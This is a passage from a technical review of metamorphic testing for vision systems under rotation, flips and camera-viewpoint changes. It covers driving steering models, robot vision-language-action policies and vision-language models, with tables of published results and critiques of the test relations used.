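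Paths over 30 seconds vary more from run to run, which raises s, so a change has to be larger before the test detects it. The lower long-term rates therefore do not show that YNet handles long predictions better. The mirroring relation also assumes that pedestrians favor neither side. If pedestrians on the campus tend to keep to the right, those in the mirrored scene keep to the left, and a correct model might predict a different spread of paths.

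### Which change exposes which error

Rotation caused large errors in several tasks, but the kind of error differed between tasks. The rates and scores come from different tests, so they cannot be used to rank the systems.

| System | Change | Main discrepancy |
|---|---|---|
| Five detectors in *ContextShift* | Object rotated or shrunk | Missed objects |
| Five detectors in *ContextShift* | Object moved | Missed objects, but far fewer |
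| YOLOv11 screw detectors | Patch of colour, no movement | Relabelled objects for two models, misplaced boxes for the third |
| MediaPipe Holistic | Left-right mirroring, with greyscale as a second rule | Displaced hand keypoints more often than body keypoints |
| Nine depth models | Camera roll | Distorted shapes |
| Nine depth models | Dolly zoom | Errors that vary greatly between versions of a scene |
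| YNet | Mirroring | A changed spread of paths, often with an equally good closest path in short-term tests |
| YNet | Rescaling | A changed spread of paths, more often than after mirroring |

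## How do driving systems and robots respond when the viewpoint changes?

In simulated tests from 2025 and 2026, robot controllers that completed over 90% of their tasks with the camera in its usual place often failed most of them once the camera moved. Newer training methods recover much of the lost performance. The evidence on driving is older and rests on a metamorphic relation that is often wrong.

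Driving systems and robots output actions, so the expected output after a viewpoint change depends on what the camera is attached to. If the camera stands on a tripod beside a robot arm, moving it changes the picture but not the movement the arm has to make, so the tester can use an invariance relation. If the camera is fixed to a car, a new view usually means the car has moved, and the correct steering angle may change too.

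### DeepTest and the steering angle

Tian, Jana and colleagues (2017) built DeepTest to test networks that steer a car from camera pictures. They chose three entries from a competition run by the online school Udacity:

- **Rambo**, which came second, combines three convolutional networks and uses the differences between three consecutive frames.
- **Chauffeur**, which came third, extracts features with a convolutional network and passes those of the last 100 frames to a recurrent network, a type that carries information from one frame to the next.
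- **Epoch**, which came sixth, is a single convolutional network. Tian and colleagues trained it themselves from its developers' instructions.

DeepTest used ten settings for each geometric transformation. It shifted images by 10 to 100 pixels, with equal horizontal and vertical shifts, rotated them by 3° to 30°, scaled them by factors of 1.5 to 6 and sheared them by factors of −0.1 to −1. It also changed brightness, contrast and sharpness, and added rain or fog.

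To find useful combinations, DeepTest relies on neuron coverage, the share of a network's neurons that the test pictures activate. The search works as follows:

1. It takes a picture, picks two transformations with random settings and applies both.
2. If the new picture activates neurons that no earlier picture did, the search keeps it as a test and as a starting point for further changes. It also tries the same two transformations again first.
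3. Otherwise it tries other transformations, and moves to another picture after a fixed number of failures.

In Chauffeur's convolutional network, 100 source pictures activated 46% of the neurons. Adding 7,000 pictures with one transformation each raised this to 75%, while the guided search reached 88% with 254 new pictures. But a picture that activates new neurons does not necessarily reveal an error. Coverage correlated strongly with the steering angle for Epoch (0.78) but hardly at all for Chauffeur and Rambo (about −0.1). Weihl and colleagues later left neuron coverage out of their study because other researchers had found its value inconclusive.

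The simplest relation would require the same steering angle before and after the transformation. Tian and colleagues considered this too strict, since a car can safely follow slightly different angles, and used

(θ̂ − θₜ)² ≤ λ · MSE.

Here θ̂ is the human label for the source picture, θₜ is the model's angle for the transformed picture, and MSE is the model's mean squared error on the original pictures. A larger λ allows larger deviations. Because θ̂ is a human label, the test isn't label-free. A label-free version would replace θ̂ with the model's own output for the source picture.

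The resulting tolerance is wide. The models express steering angles as fractions of 25°, the car's maximum. Chauffeur's MSE was 0.06, so with λ = 5 the predicted angle may differ from the label by √(5 × 0.06) ≈ 0.55, or nearly 14°.

Tian and colleagues also recognised that a large rotation can change the correct angle, so they counted violations only for settings where the MSE on the transformed pictures stayed within 0.03 of the original MSE. This filter removes settings that make the label wrong, but it also removes settings that a model handles badly on most pictures. A model without reported violations may be robust, or the filter may have excluded its worst results.

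| Transformation | Chauffeur | Epoch | Rambo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shift | 21 | 35 | None reported |
| Rotation | None reported | 13 | None reported |
| Scaling | None reported | 10 | None reported |
| Shear | None reported | None reported | 23 |

These 102 violations are under 2% of the 6,339 that DeepTest reported. Fog alone accounted for 4,448, but the filter did not apply to fog. The counts also depend heavily on the tolerance. With the same filter, the geometric and simple photometric changes together produced 23,391 violations at λ = 1, 330 at λ = 5 and 3 at λ = 10. Tian and colleagues inspected the 330 by hand and judged 27 to be false alarms, including one for a shift of 50 pixels.

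They then retrained Epoch with some of the generated pictures. Its error fell from 0.18 to 0.10 on new foggy pictures and from 0.13 to 0.07 on rainy ones. The retraining used no shifted, rotated, scaled or sheared pictures, so these results don't show whether retraining also works for geometric changes.

### When the steering angle should change

DeepTest uses affine transformations to imitate changes in the camera's perspective and checks that the steering stays nearly the same. But shifting the image to the right resembles turning the car to the left, which calls for a correction to the right.

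The size of that correction can be estimated. Suppose the focal length is 500 pixels and the tester shifts the picture 100 pixels to the right. Near the centre, this resembles a car that has turned about 11° to the left. Let ψ be this heading error, L the distance between the axles and d the distance to the point on the lane's centre line where the car should rejoin it. For a car that follows a circular arc to that point, the steering angle in radians is about

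2L sin ψ / d.

With L = 2.7 metres and d = 10 metres, the wheels have to turn about 6° to the right. A tolerance of 14° passes both a model that makes this correction and one that ignores the shift. A tolerance of 3° is worse, because the test then fails the model that steers back to its lane and passes the one that doesn't.

Developers were already training networks to make such corrections. In *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars*, Bojarski and colleagues (2016) added shifted views to their training data and adjusted the steering labels to bring the car back on course. Two of Rambo's three networks follow the design from that work. A model that has learned to make these corrections well should violate a relation that requires the steering to stay constant.

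Sometimes the steering angle must stay the same when the viewpoint changes, such as when a mechanic remounts the camera slightly to the left but the car is still in the middle of its lane. The road may look the same in this image as it would from a car that has drifted left. No single rule for the output fits both cases, so the tester has to decide which one the image represents, and the model needs information from outside the image about where its camera is mounted.

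Moving the whole scene avoids this difficulty. Lindvall, Porter and colleagues (2017) used this idea for simulated drones in *Metamorphic Model-Based Testing of Autonomous Systems*. If the drone, the obstacles and the destination all turn by 90° together, nothing changes from the drone's point of view, so its flight path must also turn by 90°. The relation is exact as long as wind and other outside influences turn too. It can reveal faults in how the system handles coordinates or compass directions, but it is a poor test of vision because the drone's camera records almost the same images as before.

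### New camera positions in real scenes

Weihl and colleagues tested vision systems on views from new camera positions, which they rendered with N2R-Tester, their tool based on neural radiance fields. They filmed five underwater walls with a remotely operated drone, as a robot would during an inspection. For the aerial case, they used handheld footage instead of drone footage, circling a plane, a bulldozer, a car, a truck and a bicycle.

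Each scene had six camera movements. Four moved the camera a small or large distance, either sideways while turning left or right, or vertically while tilting. The other two combined the small movements with a slight roll. All six kept the main object or area in view.

For the aerial scenes, the study tested the ImageNet classifiers MobileNet, EfficientNet, Xception and VGG16. The main relation required the most probable class to stay the same. Two others limited the change across all 1,000 class probabilities. These classifiers don't return bounding boxes, so the study doesn't show whether an obstacle detector would place an object correctly after the movement.

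For the underwater scenes, Weihl and colleagues tested four interest point detectors: SIFT, ORB, SuperPoint and UnSuperPoint. Such a program marks distinctive points in a picture, and a robot can estimate its own position by following them from frame to frame. The two relations were:

- **Repeatability.** A homography projects the points from one picture into the other. The score is the share of points that then have a partner within two pixels.
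- **Spread.** The score is the area that the points cover in both pictures, divided by the area that they cover in either.

The homography makes repeatability easy to calculate, but when the camera moves sideways, it is exact only for a flat surface, and marine growth covered these walls. Suppose the focal length is 1,000 pixels, the wall is 2 metres away and the camera moves 0.2 metres. A point on the wall shifts by 100 pixels, while a point on a plant that sticks out 10 centimetres shifts by about 105. A homography fitted to the wall predicts 100 pixels for both, so a detector that follows the plant perfectly still exceeds the two-pixel limit.

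Weihl and colleagues counted a violation when a score deviated by more than 10%, 20% or 50%. They compared camera movements with changes that imitate camera faults, such as altered brightness, a patch of noise and small black patches. The camera movements caused a higher median number of violations on two measures, the distance between class probabilities and the spread of points, and more repeatability violations at the 10% limit. In one case, MobileNet labelled a vehicle scene "trash can" with 53% confidence after a large vertical movement. In another, SuperPoint's repeatability fell to 0.37.

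Replacing a photograph with a render from the same position also changed the programs' outputs. MobileNet had the lowest agreement in 13 of 15 combinations of scene and measure. ORB kept its individual points most consistently, while SuperPoint and SIFT were best at finding points in the same areas. Anyone choosing a detector from these tests would therefore need to know which property the rest of the navigation software depends on. The study measures only the interest points, not the resulting error in the robot's estimated position.

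### Moving the object that a robot must reach

A vision-language-action (VLA) model receives camera images and an instruction such as "pick the apple", and returns movements for a robot arm. Benchmarks usually check only whether the task succeeded. In one simulated task, for example, the robot passes if it lifts an object at least 2 centimetres for five consecutive frames, even if the arm knocks over other objects on the way.

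Valle, Segura and colleagues (2026), in *Metamorphic Testing of Vision–Language Action–Enabled Robots*, compared the paths of the robot's hand. They tested OpenVLA, π0, SpatialVLA, GR00T-N1.5 and EO-1 with two simulated robots and four tasks. They applied five metamorphic relations to each of 1,864 runs in which a model had completed its task, giving 9,320 test pairs.

One of the five relations is geometric. The tester moves the target object across the table by Δp, and the hand's path must change by a matching amount:

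α‖Δp‖ ≤ D ≤ β‖Δp‖.

‖Δp‖ is the distance the object moved, and D is the Fréchet distance between the two paths. Suppose two people each walk along one of the paths, at any speed but never backwards, while holding opposite ends of a rope. D is the length of the shortest rope that lets both reach the end of their paths.

If the object moves 10 centimetres, with α = 0.5 and β = 2, D must lie between 5 and 20 centimetres. A robot that reaches for the object's old place follows almost the same path as before, so D is close to zero, below the lower limit. A robot whose path shifts by 30 centimetres exceeds the upper limit. The relation uses a range because the arm's joints limit its movements, and the best path to the new place may not be a shifted copy of the old one.

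The right limits depend on the task. If both paths end at the object, their ends are 10 centimetres apart, so D cannot be smaller than that and α could be close to 1. If the robot then carries the object to a container that has not moved, both paths end in the same place and D may be smaller. Valle and colleagues do not report the values of α and β they used.

The relation exposed problems with motion safety and control, as well as robots that did not adapt their movement consistently or in proportion to the object's new position. A success check misses such faults if the object still ends up where it should. The success checks generally passed runs with unstable grasps, minor collisions and needlessly long paths.

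Across all five relations, the metamorphic relations and the success checks found partly different failures. With a tolerance of 0.2 metres, 1,991 pairs violated a relation although the robot completed its task, 1,776 failed the task without violating the relation, and 2,519 did both. Valle and colleagues asked two experts to describe 192 sampled failures from videos. Violations often involved inefficient paths, unstable control or collisions, while the failures that only the success checks found were mostly incomplete tasks or wrong sequences of actions.

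The number of violations is less informative, because Valle and colleagues set their tolerances from the distances they had observed. The tolerances of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 metres lie near the 20th, 50th and 80th percentiles of those distances, and they gave violations in 77%, 48% and 25% of all pairs. A tolerance at the median classifies roughly half the pairs as violations, however good the models are. Some VLA models also use random numbers to generate movements, so a tester should run the source scene several times to learn how much the path varies by chance, as Spieker and colleagues did for pedestrian paths.

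### Moving the camera in LIBERO-Plus

In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) also moved target objects and found that success dropped significantly, whereas adding distracting objects had little effect on several of the same models. They concluded that the models had partly memorised where the objects usually are, which would explain why a robot reaches for an object's old position.

The study used LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm, and changed the camera that views the scene from outside. The camera moved away to as much as twice its usual distance, moved around the scene by 15° to 75°, or turned in place by 2° to 10°. The robot, the objects and the instruction stayed the same, so the correct movement did too.

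The table gives the share of tasks completed.

| Model | Usual camera | Changed camera |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 76.5% | 1.1% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1% | 59.7% |
| OpenVLA-OFT, scene camera only | 95.3% | 16.8% |
| OpenVLA-OFT, trained on all task groups together | 97.6% | 57.9% |
| π0 | 94.2% | 15.8% |
| π0-fast | 85.5% | 66.4% |
| Nora | 87.9% | 4.0% |
| WorldVLA | 79.1% | 0.3% |
| UniVLA | 95.2% | 4.3% |
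| RIPT-VLA | 97.5% | 58.3% |

How well a robot model performs from the usual camera viewpoint poorly predicts how well it performs when the viewpoint changes. UniVLA's task success rate was nearly ten percentage points higher than π0-fast's before the change and 62 points lower after it.

Much of the difference between the OpenVLA-OFT versions comes from a second camera on the robot's wrist. Fei and colleagues left that camera in place, so the model still had one familiar view. The version with the wrist camera completed 59.7% of the tasks, and the version without it completed 16.8%. A wrist camera doesn't guarantee robustness, though, since π0 takes several camera images and completed only 15.8%.

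These results come from a success check that someone has to define for each task, so the method is not label-free.

Fei and colleagues then selected 10,030 harder tasks, 1,599 of them with camera changes, and trained OpenVLA-OFT further on over 20,000 successful runs under varied conditions. Success under camera changes rose from 55.6% to 92.8%. But the training cameras differed from the test cameras by only 5°, so this result does not show how the model would handle a distant new camera position. The training data included no new starting positions for the arm, and success when the starting position changed rose only from 21.7% to 30.3%. This suggests that most of the camera gain came from seeing similar cameras in training.

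Real installations may change in several ways at once. Fei and colleagues tested OpenVLA-OFT with pairs of changes, such as a moved camera and different lighting. The pairs caused more failures than the results for each change alone would predict if the two effects were independent.

### Training for the same action from every view

In *Cross-View Action Consistency for Camera-Robust Vision-Language-Action Policies*, Huang, Wei and colleagues (2026) required a model to act the same way from each camera position, which training on more positions does not do by itself. They made 338,575 pairs of images by resetting the simulator to a recorded moment and rendering it from the usual camera and from a moved one. Both images in a pair show the same physical state, so the correct action is identical.

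Their model, π0.5, generates an action by starting from random numbers and adjusting them in small steps until they form a movement. At each step, the network predicts a velocity v, which gives the direction and size of the adjustment. For each pair of pictures, training minimises

error against the demonstrated action + 0.1 · ‖v₁ − v₂‖²,

where v₁ and v₂ are the predictions from the usual and the moved camera for the same random numbers. The second term turns the invariance relation into a training goal, because it is zero only when both views lead to the same adjustment. After training, the robot needs just one ordinary picture at a time, and nobody has to measure the camera's position.

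Huang and colleagues tested the model on the camera tasks from LIBERO-Plus. They blacked out the wrist camera so that the robot could not rely on an unchanged view. Their figures are therefore not comparable with those of Fei and colleagues.

| Training of π0.5 | Usual camera | Changed camera |
|---|---|---|
| Usual camera only | 91.1% | 16.8% |
| Pictures from varied cameras, unpaired | 78.7% | 74.7% |
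| Matched pairs, without the second term | 93.6% | 79.8% |
| Matched pairs, with the second term | 94.2% | 87.2% |
| Wrongly matched pairs, with the second term | 50.8% | 25.8% |

The third and fourth rows use the same pictures, so the second term accounts for the gain of 7.4 percentage points. The last row tests whether making predictions more similar helps regardless of which pictures are compared. In that row, the second term compared pictures of different moments, which require different actions, and success collapsed even though each picture still had its correct demonstrated action.

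Success also depended on the kind of camera change. With training on the usual camera only, turning the camera by up to 10° cut success by about half, to 45.7%. Moving the camera around the scene reduced it to 13.2%, and changing the camera's distance reduced it to 1.1%. After the new training, these figures rose to 90.6%, 87.9% and 81.9%.

The training and test cameras covered the same three types of changes. When Huang and colleagues trained on only part of the range, the method still helped at camera positions outside that part, most clearly when the camera moved sideways around the scene. They also tested a real robot on three tabletop tasks, with ten runs per task and camera placement. At camera placements not used in training, success rose from 53.3% to 74.4%.

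### Restoring the view from the training camera

A robot can also keep its old model if a program converts each new picture into the view the model was trained on. *AnyCamVLA* (Heo, Woo and colleagues, 2026) does this with LVSM, a view synthesis network that, unlike a neural radiance field, needs no separate training for each scene. LVSM takes the current pictures and the positions and lens settings of the current and training cameras, and renders the training views. Rendering two views takes about 37 milliseconds on a graphics card, fast enough for a controller that acts ten times per second.

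Heo and colleagues moved the scene camera by up to 15 centimetres and 60° in the LIBERO tasks and left the wrist camera unchanged. The table gives success for small, medium and large changes.

| Model | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 85.2% | 54.9% | 46.2% |
| OpenVLA-OFT with restored views | 95.2% | 83.8% | 77.8% |
| π0.5 | 92.4% | 72.2% | 45.0% |
| π0.5 trained on extra camera views | 87.6% | 87.9% | 86.2% |
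| GeoAwareVLA | 87.1% | 87.2% | 84.0% |
| π0.5 with restored views | 96.4% | 94.8% | 92.5% |

The benefit of restoring the pictures depends on the model that receives them. In a group of tasks that differ mainly in the object to pick up, π0.5 completed 98.2% after large viewpoint changes, while OpenVLA-OFT completed only 49.6% with the same method.

Simpler conversions show why a camera movement is hard to undo. Heo and colleagues compared several methods with π0.5 on the longest tasks. From the usual viewpoint, π0.5 completed 92.4% of these tasks.

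| Conversion of the picture | Success with a changed scene camera |
|---|---|
| None | 49.0% |
| Homography for the table surface | 31.7% |
| Projection with exact depths from the simulator | 81.1% |
| LVSM without extra training | 33.2% |
| LVSM after training on simulated scenes | 88.6% |

The robot was less successful with the homography than with no conversion at all. The homography misplaces everything that stands on the table, including the objects the robot has to grasp. Projection with exact depths put visible surfaces in the right place, and a program filled in the regions the camera had not captured. However, Heo and colleagues found that the projection left unrealistic artefacts after large viewpoint changes, which made the pictures harder for the model to interpret. LVSM had been trained on real indoor videos, so it first needed additional training on simulated pictures, which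 contained none of the objects in the test scenes and no robot actions.

Heo and colleagues found that the models were even more sensitive to movement of the wrist camera, where a shift of only 3 centimetres could halve the success rate. After wrist camera changes, π0.5 completed an average of 28.6% of the longest tasks, compared with 83.1% with training on extra views and 88.6% with restored views. GeoAwareVLA, which is designed to extract three-dimensional structure from the pictures themselves, completed only 5.2%. A test that moved only the scene camera would have missed this weakness, because GeoAwareVLA did well under that change. Heo and colleagues suspect that it represents the scene relative to the wrist camera, so moving this camera misaligns everything else.

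Heo and colleagues replaced one of a real robot arm's two camera views and ran four tasks ten times each. When the new view was not converted back to the training viewpoint, the arm usually reached the right area but failed to grasp or place the object precisely. With conversion, its success was comparable to that from the training viewpoint. The method also worked with handheld cameras, including a phone, using markers on the table to determine the camera's position.

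Restoring the view can fail when the robot's only camera is far from its training position, or when large parts of the scene are hidden. Unlike Huang and colleagues' method, it also requires a known camera position at every moment. If the demonstrations came from many different cameras, there is no single training view to restore.

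## Are vision-language models consistent across rotations, flips and viewpoints?

Vision-language models usually name the same objects after a picture is rotated. In tests from 2025 and 2026, they did much worse when the answer depended on the rotation itself or on the directions between objects. The newest model tested was GPT-5.2, from December 2025, so the results cover only that generation and older ones.

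### Three abilities

A VLM's expected output depends on the tester's question as well as the transformation. Suppose a photograph shows a mug to the left of a knife.

| Ability | Example question | Change to the picture | Expected answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping an answer | "Which objects are on the table?" | Any rotation or flip | Still "a mug and a knife" |
| Recognising a rotation | "How far has this picture been turned?" | A further quarter turn | 90° more than before |
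| Converting a spatial answer | "Is the mug left or right of the knife?" | Left-right flip | "Right" instead of "left" |

Keeping the same answer is an invariance relation, and the other two are equivariance relations. A model can satisfy one of these relations and fail another. For example, if a model's internal description of a picture stayed exactly the same under rotation, the model could name the mug and the knife at every angle, but it could not tell that the picture had been rotated.

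Spatial words convert as follows:

| Original answer | After a left-right flip | After an upside-down flip | After a clockwise quarter turn | After swapping the two objects in the question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left of | Right of | Left of | Above | Right of |
| Above | Above | Below | Right of | Below |
| In front of | In front of | In front of | In front of | Behind |

These rules apply to directions in the picture. If a lamp hangs above a table and the tester turns the photograph 90° clockwise, the lamp is to the right of the table in the picture, but anyone who recognises the scene knows that it still hangs above the table. Both answers are reasonable unless the question specifies whether it means directions in the picture or in the scene.

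### Naming and describing the objects

*Semantic Richness or Geometric Reasoning?* (Qiu, Meurer and colleagues, April 2026) tested GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro and four Qwen models on photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches. The researchers showed each model a picture together with a copy turned by 90°, 180° or 270°. The model had to choose the main object from seven names, such as dog, guitar or house. Accuracy ranged from 94.5% to 100% and was lowest for sketches.

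The models saw the upright picture alongside the turned copy, so a model could name the object from the upright picture and ignore the copy. A stricter test would show each picture alone and compare the two answers, as MetaVLM did with object counts.

A caption gives the tester more to check than a single name. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *SPOLRE*, rearranged the objects in a photograph and required the caption to mention the same objects in the same numbers. Their tool works as follows:

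1. A segmentation model outlines the objects. If one object partly hides another, the tool removes the one in front, fills the gap and segments the picture again.
2. The tool shifts, rotates, rescales or mirrors randomly chosen outlines. Each shift stays small enough to keep the object inside the frame.
3. An image generator draws a new picture from the rearranged outlines.
4. The tested system writes a caption for the new picture.
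5. A language program extracts the objects and their numbers from the caption and compares them with the human caption of the source photograph.

Because of the human caption in step 5, the test, like DeepTest, is not label-free.

Liu and colleagues used the tool to produce 10,000 pictures from 200 photographs, then gave the pictures to seven captioning systems. The tool reported 34,430 errors, of which two reviewers confirmed 31,544 (91.6%). The confirmed errors affect about 45% of all captions, ranging from 30% for BLIP to 62% for Microsoft's Azure service.

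These rates do not isolate the effect of movement. The generator redraws the whole picture, including the textures, so an object may become hard to recognise even if its outline stays in place. A tester could measure the effect of redrawing by generating pictures from the unmoved outlines. A caption also counts as wrong if it omits an object that the human caption mentioned, although a good caption may leave out minor objects. Because the check covers only names and numbers, the caption "a mug to the left of a knife" passes wherever the mug ends up. The captioning systems date from 2024 or earlier.

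### Recognising a turned picture

In *RotBench*, Niu, Cho and colleagues (2025) asked models how far a picture had been rotated. They cropped each picture to a square so that its shape gave no clue, then rotated it counter-clockwise by 0°, 90°, 180° or 270°. The model chose from these four angles, listed in random order. The table gives the models' accuracy, without extra help, on 50 pictures whose orientation is less obvious than usual.

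| Model | 0° | 90° | 180° | 270° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 99% | 99% | 99% | 97% |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 41% | 81% | 59% |
| o3 | 100% | 45% | 70% | 48% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100% | 50% | 72% | 40% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 96% | 38% | 48% | 30% |
| GPT-4.1 | 95% | 63% | 85% | 19% |
| GPT-4o | 87% | 65% | 85% | 21% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 95% | 57% | 3% | 15% |

High scores on upright pictures are weak evidence on their own that a model can identify rotation. Molmo-7B scored 100% on upright pictures and 0% on all others, the same scores a program would get by always answering "0°".

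In the four-way test, GPT-5 averages exactly 50% on the 90° and 270° pictures, often mistaking them for upright or upside-down ones. Guessing the direction does not explain its errors, although a model that always noticed a quarter turn but guessed its direction would also average 50%. When Niu and colleagues told GPT-5 that the picture had made a quarter turn and asked only for the direction, it was right for 78 of 100 pictures.

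GPT-4o had trouble telling clockwise from counter-clockwise rotation. In a similar test on a larger set, it labelled more than 80% of the pictures as rotated counter-clockwise, regardless of their actual direction. In one answer, it correctly noted where the sky and the ground were, then treated 90° counter-clockwise and 270° clockwise as different rotations, although they give the same picture.

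Models also had difficulty estimating arbitrary angles of rotation. For random rotations, GPT-4o's estimates were off by 61° on average and Qwen2.5-VL-7B's by 89°, compared with 90° for random guessing.

### Matching a picture with its turned copy

Recognition is easier to test when the model is given both versions. Qiu and colleagues showed pairs of pictures and asked, "If I rotate the first image, can I get the second image?" The second picture was a rotated copy of the first in half the pairs and of a different picture in the other half.

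The images were printed English letters, handwritten characters from 50 scripts, and the pictures from the naming test. The letters and characters were rotated by 10° to 90°, and the pictures by 90°, 180° or 270°. Each table cell gives the share of true matches that the model accepted, then the share of false matches that it rejected.

| Model | Printed letters | Characters from 50 scripts | Photographs | Sketches |
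|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 53.4% / 95.1% | 70.2% / 80.9% | 99.0% / 100% | 84.8% / 99.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.6% / 100% | 55.1% / 98.7% | 85.3% / 100% | 73.2% / 99.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 31.6% / 100% | 13.5% / 99.8% | 29.2% / 100% | 5.7% / 100% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.2% / 100% | 2.1% / 100% | 0.5% / 100% | 0.8% / 100% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 5.3% / 100% | 13.6% / 94.7% | 55.3% / 100% | 14.5% / 100% |
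| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 2.1% / 100% | 2.0% / 99.5% | 18.8% / 100% | 4.5% / 100% |

The models generally rejected false matches, but most also missed many true ones. A model that answers "no" to nearly every pair will reject false matches without being able to recognize true ones, so a tester needs to measure both the share of true matches accepted and the share of false matches rejected. Qwen3-VL-8B, for example, answered "no" to almost every pair. Idefics2, an older model, had the opposite bias. On characters from the Malayalam script, it accepted 97% of true matches but rejected only 5% of false ones.

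GPT-5.2 was almost perfect on photographs, so not every model has this weakness on every kind of picture. It was less reliable on handwritten characters, where it accepted 19% of the false matches.

Qiu and colleagues conclude that models rely on recognising familiar things instead of comparing shapes. Their scaling test supports this, because when the second character was smaller than the first, every model matched printed English letters with at least 98% accuracy but characters from the 50 scripts with only 74–83%. The rotation results fit this conclusion less well, because GPT-5.2 accepted more true matches among the 50 scripts than among printed English letters. Photographs also contain more detail than sketches, which might explain part of the gap between the results for the two.

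As a control, the models compared pairs of identical characters. Five of the six models accepted at least 99% of these pairs, while Qwen2.5-VL-7B rejected 37% of those from the 50 scripts. The five models can therefore match unfamiliar characters that have not been rotated. But the difference between the control and rotation results may partly come from the wording of the questions. In the control, the models were asked whether the characters were the same, while in the rotation test they were asked whether one picture could become the other.

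Rotating a photograph by an angle that isn't a multiple of 90° leaves empty corners that must be filled, and these could also affect the result. In a further test that used rotations of 10° to 90° and white corners, Qwen3-VL-30B accepted 64.3% of true matches among photographs, compared with 29.2% for quarter and half turns. The smaller angles probably made the task easier, but the white corners may also have been a cue that the picture had been rotated.

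### What the image encoders retain

A VLM combines an image encoder with a language model, which uses the encoder's numerical output to write an answer. Either part can cause a failure, so Qiu and colleagues measured how similar the encoder's outputs were for a character and its rotated copy.

For all the encoders compared, similarity was high up to about 30° and fell at larger angles. It fell most for DINOv2 and least for SigLIP and the Qwen2.5-VL-7B encoder. For English letters, similarity fell steadily as the angle increased, but for some other scripts it rose again at certain angles.

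High similarity between the encoder's representations of a letter and its rotated copy does not prove that the encoder supports matching. The representations of two different letters may be just as similar, and in that case the language model cannot distinguish true matches from false ones by similarity alone.

In a second, more informative experiment, Qiu and colleagues trained a simple classifier to predict the angle from the encoder's representations of both pictures. It chose among nine angles from 10° to 90°, so random guessing would be right 11.1% of the time. They tested it on scripts that were not in its training data.

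| Encoder | 10° | 30° | 50° | 70° | 90° | Average of all nine angles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 98.0% | 94.7% | 82.4% | 95.6% | 99.7% | 93.3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 94.3% | 78.4% | 64.1% | 87.7% | 99.8% | 83.3% |
| CLIP | 91.3% | 79.0% | 68.1% | 85.4% | 99.1% | 83.1% |
| SigLIP | 86.5% | 71.5% | 64.0% | 84.4% | 100% | 78.3% |

The encoder of Qwen2.5-VL-7B thus retains enough information to identify most angles, yet the full model accepted only 2% of true matches from the same collection of scripts. This suggests that the language model fails to use the information. However, the classifier had an easier task, because it received only true matches and never had to determine whether two pictures showed the same character.

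### Converting "left" into "right"

A model should change its spatial statements when a picture is rotated. Niu and colleagues asked GPT-4o to describe each picture literally at all four angles and list relations such as "cow, left, farmer". Between the upright picture and its two quarter turns, 33% and 36% of the relations stayed the same, compared with 16% for the half turn.

Each of these turns should change every "left", "right", "above" or "below" relation. However, the lists also included "in front of" and "behind", which can correctly stay the same. GPT-4o may also call the farmer a man the second time, which lowers the overlap even if it fails to convert the direction. The percentages therefore only roughly indicate how many answers GPT-4o failed to convert.

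In *INTCORT*, Sun, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested conversion more directly. They collected 141 questions about spatial relations that Qwen2-VL-7B had answered incorrectly, then made three variants of each by flipping the picture left to right, flipping it upside down, or reversing the question (for example, "Where is the knife in relation to the mug?"). They converted each new answer back to fit the original picture and question. For 130 of the 141 questions (92.2%), at least one of the three converted answers was correct.

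Sun and colleagues take this as evidence that another view can recover the right answer, but chance could produce much of the effect. If a question has two possible answers, three independent guesses include the correct one 87.5% of the time. The result is stronger evidence that the model is inconsistent. A model that converted its answers consistently would have repeated its original mistake in every view, so the model violated at least one relation on each of the 130 questions. To judge how reliably a violation indicates a wrong answer, a tester would also need the violation rate among questions the model answered correctly.

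### Relations between a robot's views

A robot's camera moves through a scene, so its pictures can show the same objects from several positions. *MetaSpace* (Xu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) builds metamorphic tests from such pictures. It uses recordings from three kinds of simulated robot: 60 from a household robot, 48 from a robot arm and 50 from a drone.

The tool selects two or three moments from a recording and queries the agent, a VLM acting as the robot's controller, about its movement or objects in view. An object detector supplies bounding boxes for these objects, so that a failure to find an object is not mistaken for a spatial error. The tool then checks the answers against six relations.

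| Relation | Rule | Example of a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Transitivity | The directions from A to B and from B to C must combine into the direction from A to C | B is east of A and C is north of B, but the agent places C southwest of A |
| Symmetry | Reversing a movement or a pair of objects reverses the direction and keeps the distance | The agent reports a forward movement in both directions |
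| Contradiction | Two positions have only one direction and one distance between them | The agent accepts both "two steps" and "three steps" |
| Triangle inequality | The direct distance cannot exceed the sum of two distances through a third point | A to B and B to C are two steps each, but A to C is six |
| Size-depth consistency | An object's size in the picture is inversely proportional to its distance | The object looks half as large, but the agent reports the same distance |
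| Size-ratio consistency | The ratio between two objects' real sizes stays the same | A door is twice as tall as a chair in one picture and three times as tall in the next |

**Reversed movement.** Suppose a robot takes a picture, moves two steps forward and takes another. An agent shown the pictures in this order should answer "forward, two steps", and if the tester reverses the order, it should answer "backward, two steps". The tester can check that the two answers give the same distance in opposite directions without knowing how far the robot really moved.

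The rule holds only if the robot's heading stays fixed. If the robot steps forward and then turns left by 90°, its old position is now on its left, so an agent that correctly describes the reverse movement as leftward breaks the rule.

**Size-depth consistency.** Let S₁ and S₂ be an object's sizes in two pictures and D₁ and D₂ the distances that the agent estimates. Xu and colleagues require

|S₁/S₂ − D₂/D₁| < 0.1,

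which follows from the pinhole camera formula for size and distance. If a kettle is 120 pixels high in one picture and 80 in another, the size ratio is 1.5. Estimates of 2 and 3 metres pass, while 2 and 2.5 metres give a ratio of 1.25 and fail. Estimates of 4 and 6 metres also pass, because an error that doubles every distance cancels out.

**Size-ratio consistency.** Here the agent estimates the real heights H of two objects, a and b, in each picture. The ratio must stay nearly the same:

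|H₁(a)/H₁(b) − H₂(a)/H₂(b)| < 0.05.

Xu and colleagues compare ratios instead of heights because simulators often stretch or rescale their 3D models. An agent can pass this test from general knowledge, without measuring anything in the picture, if it always says that a refrigerator is 1.8 metres tall and a chair is 0.9 metres tall.

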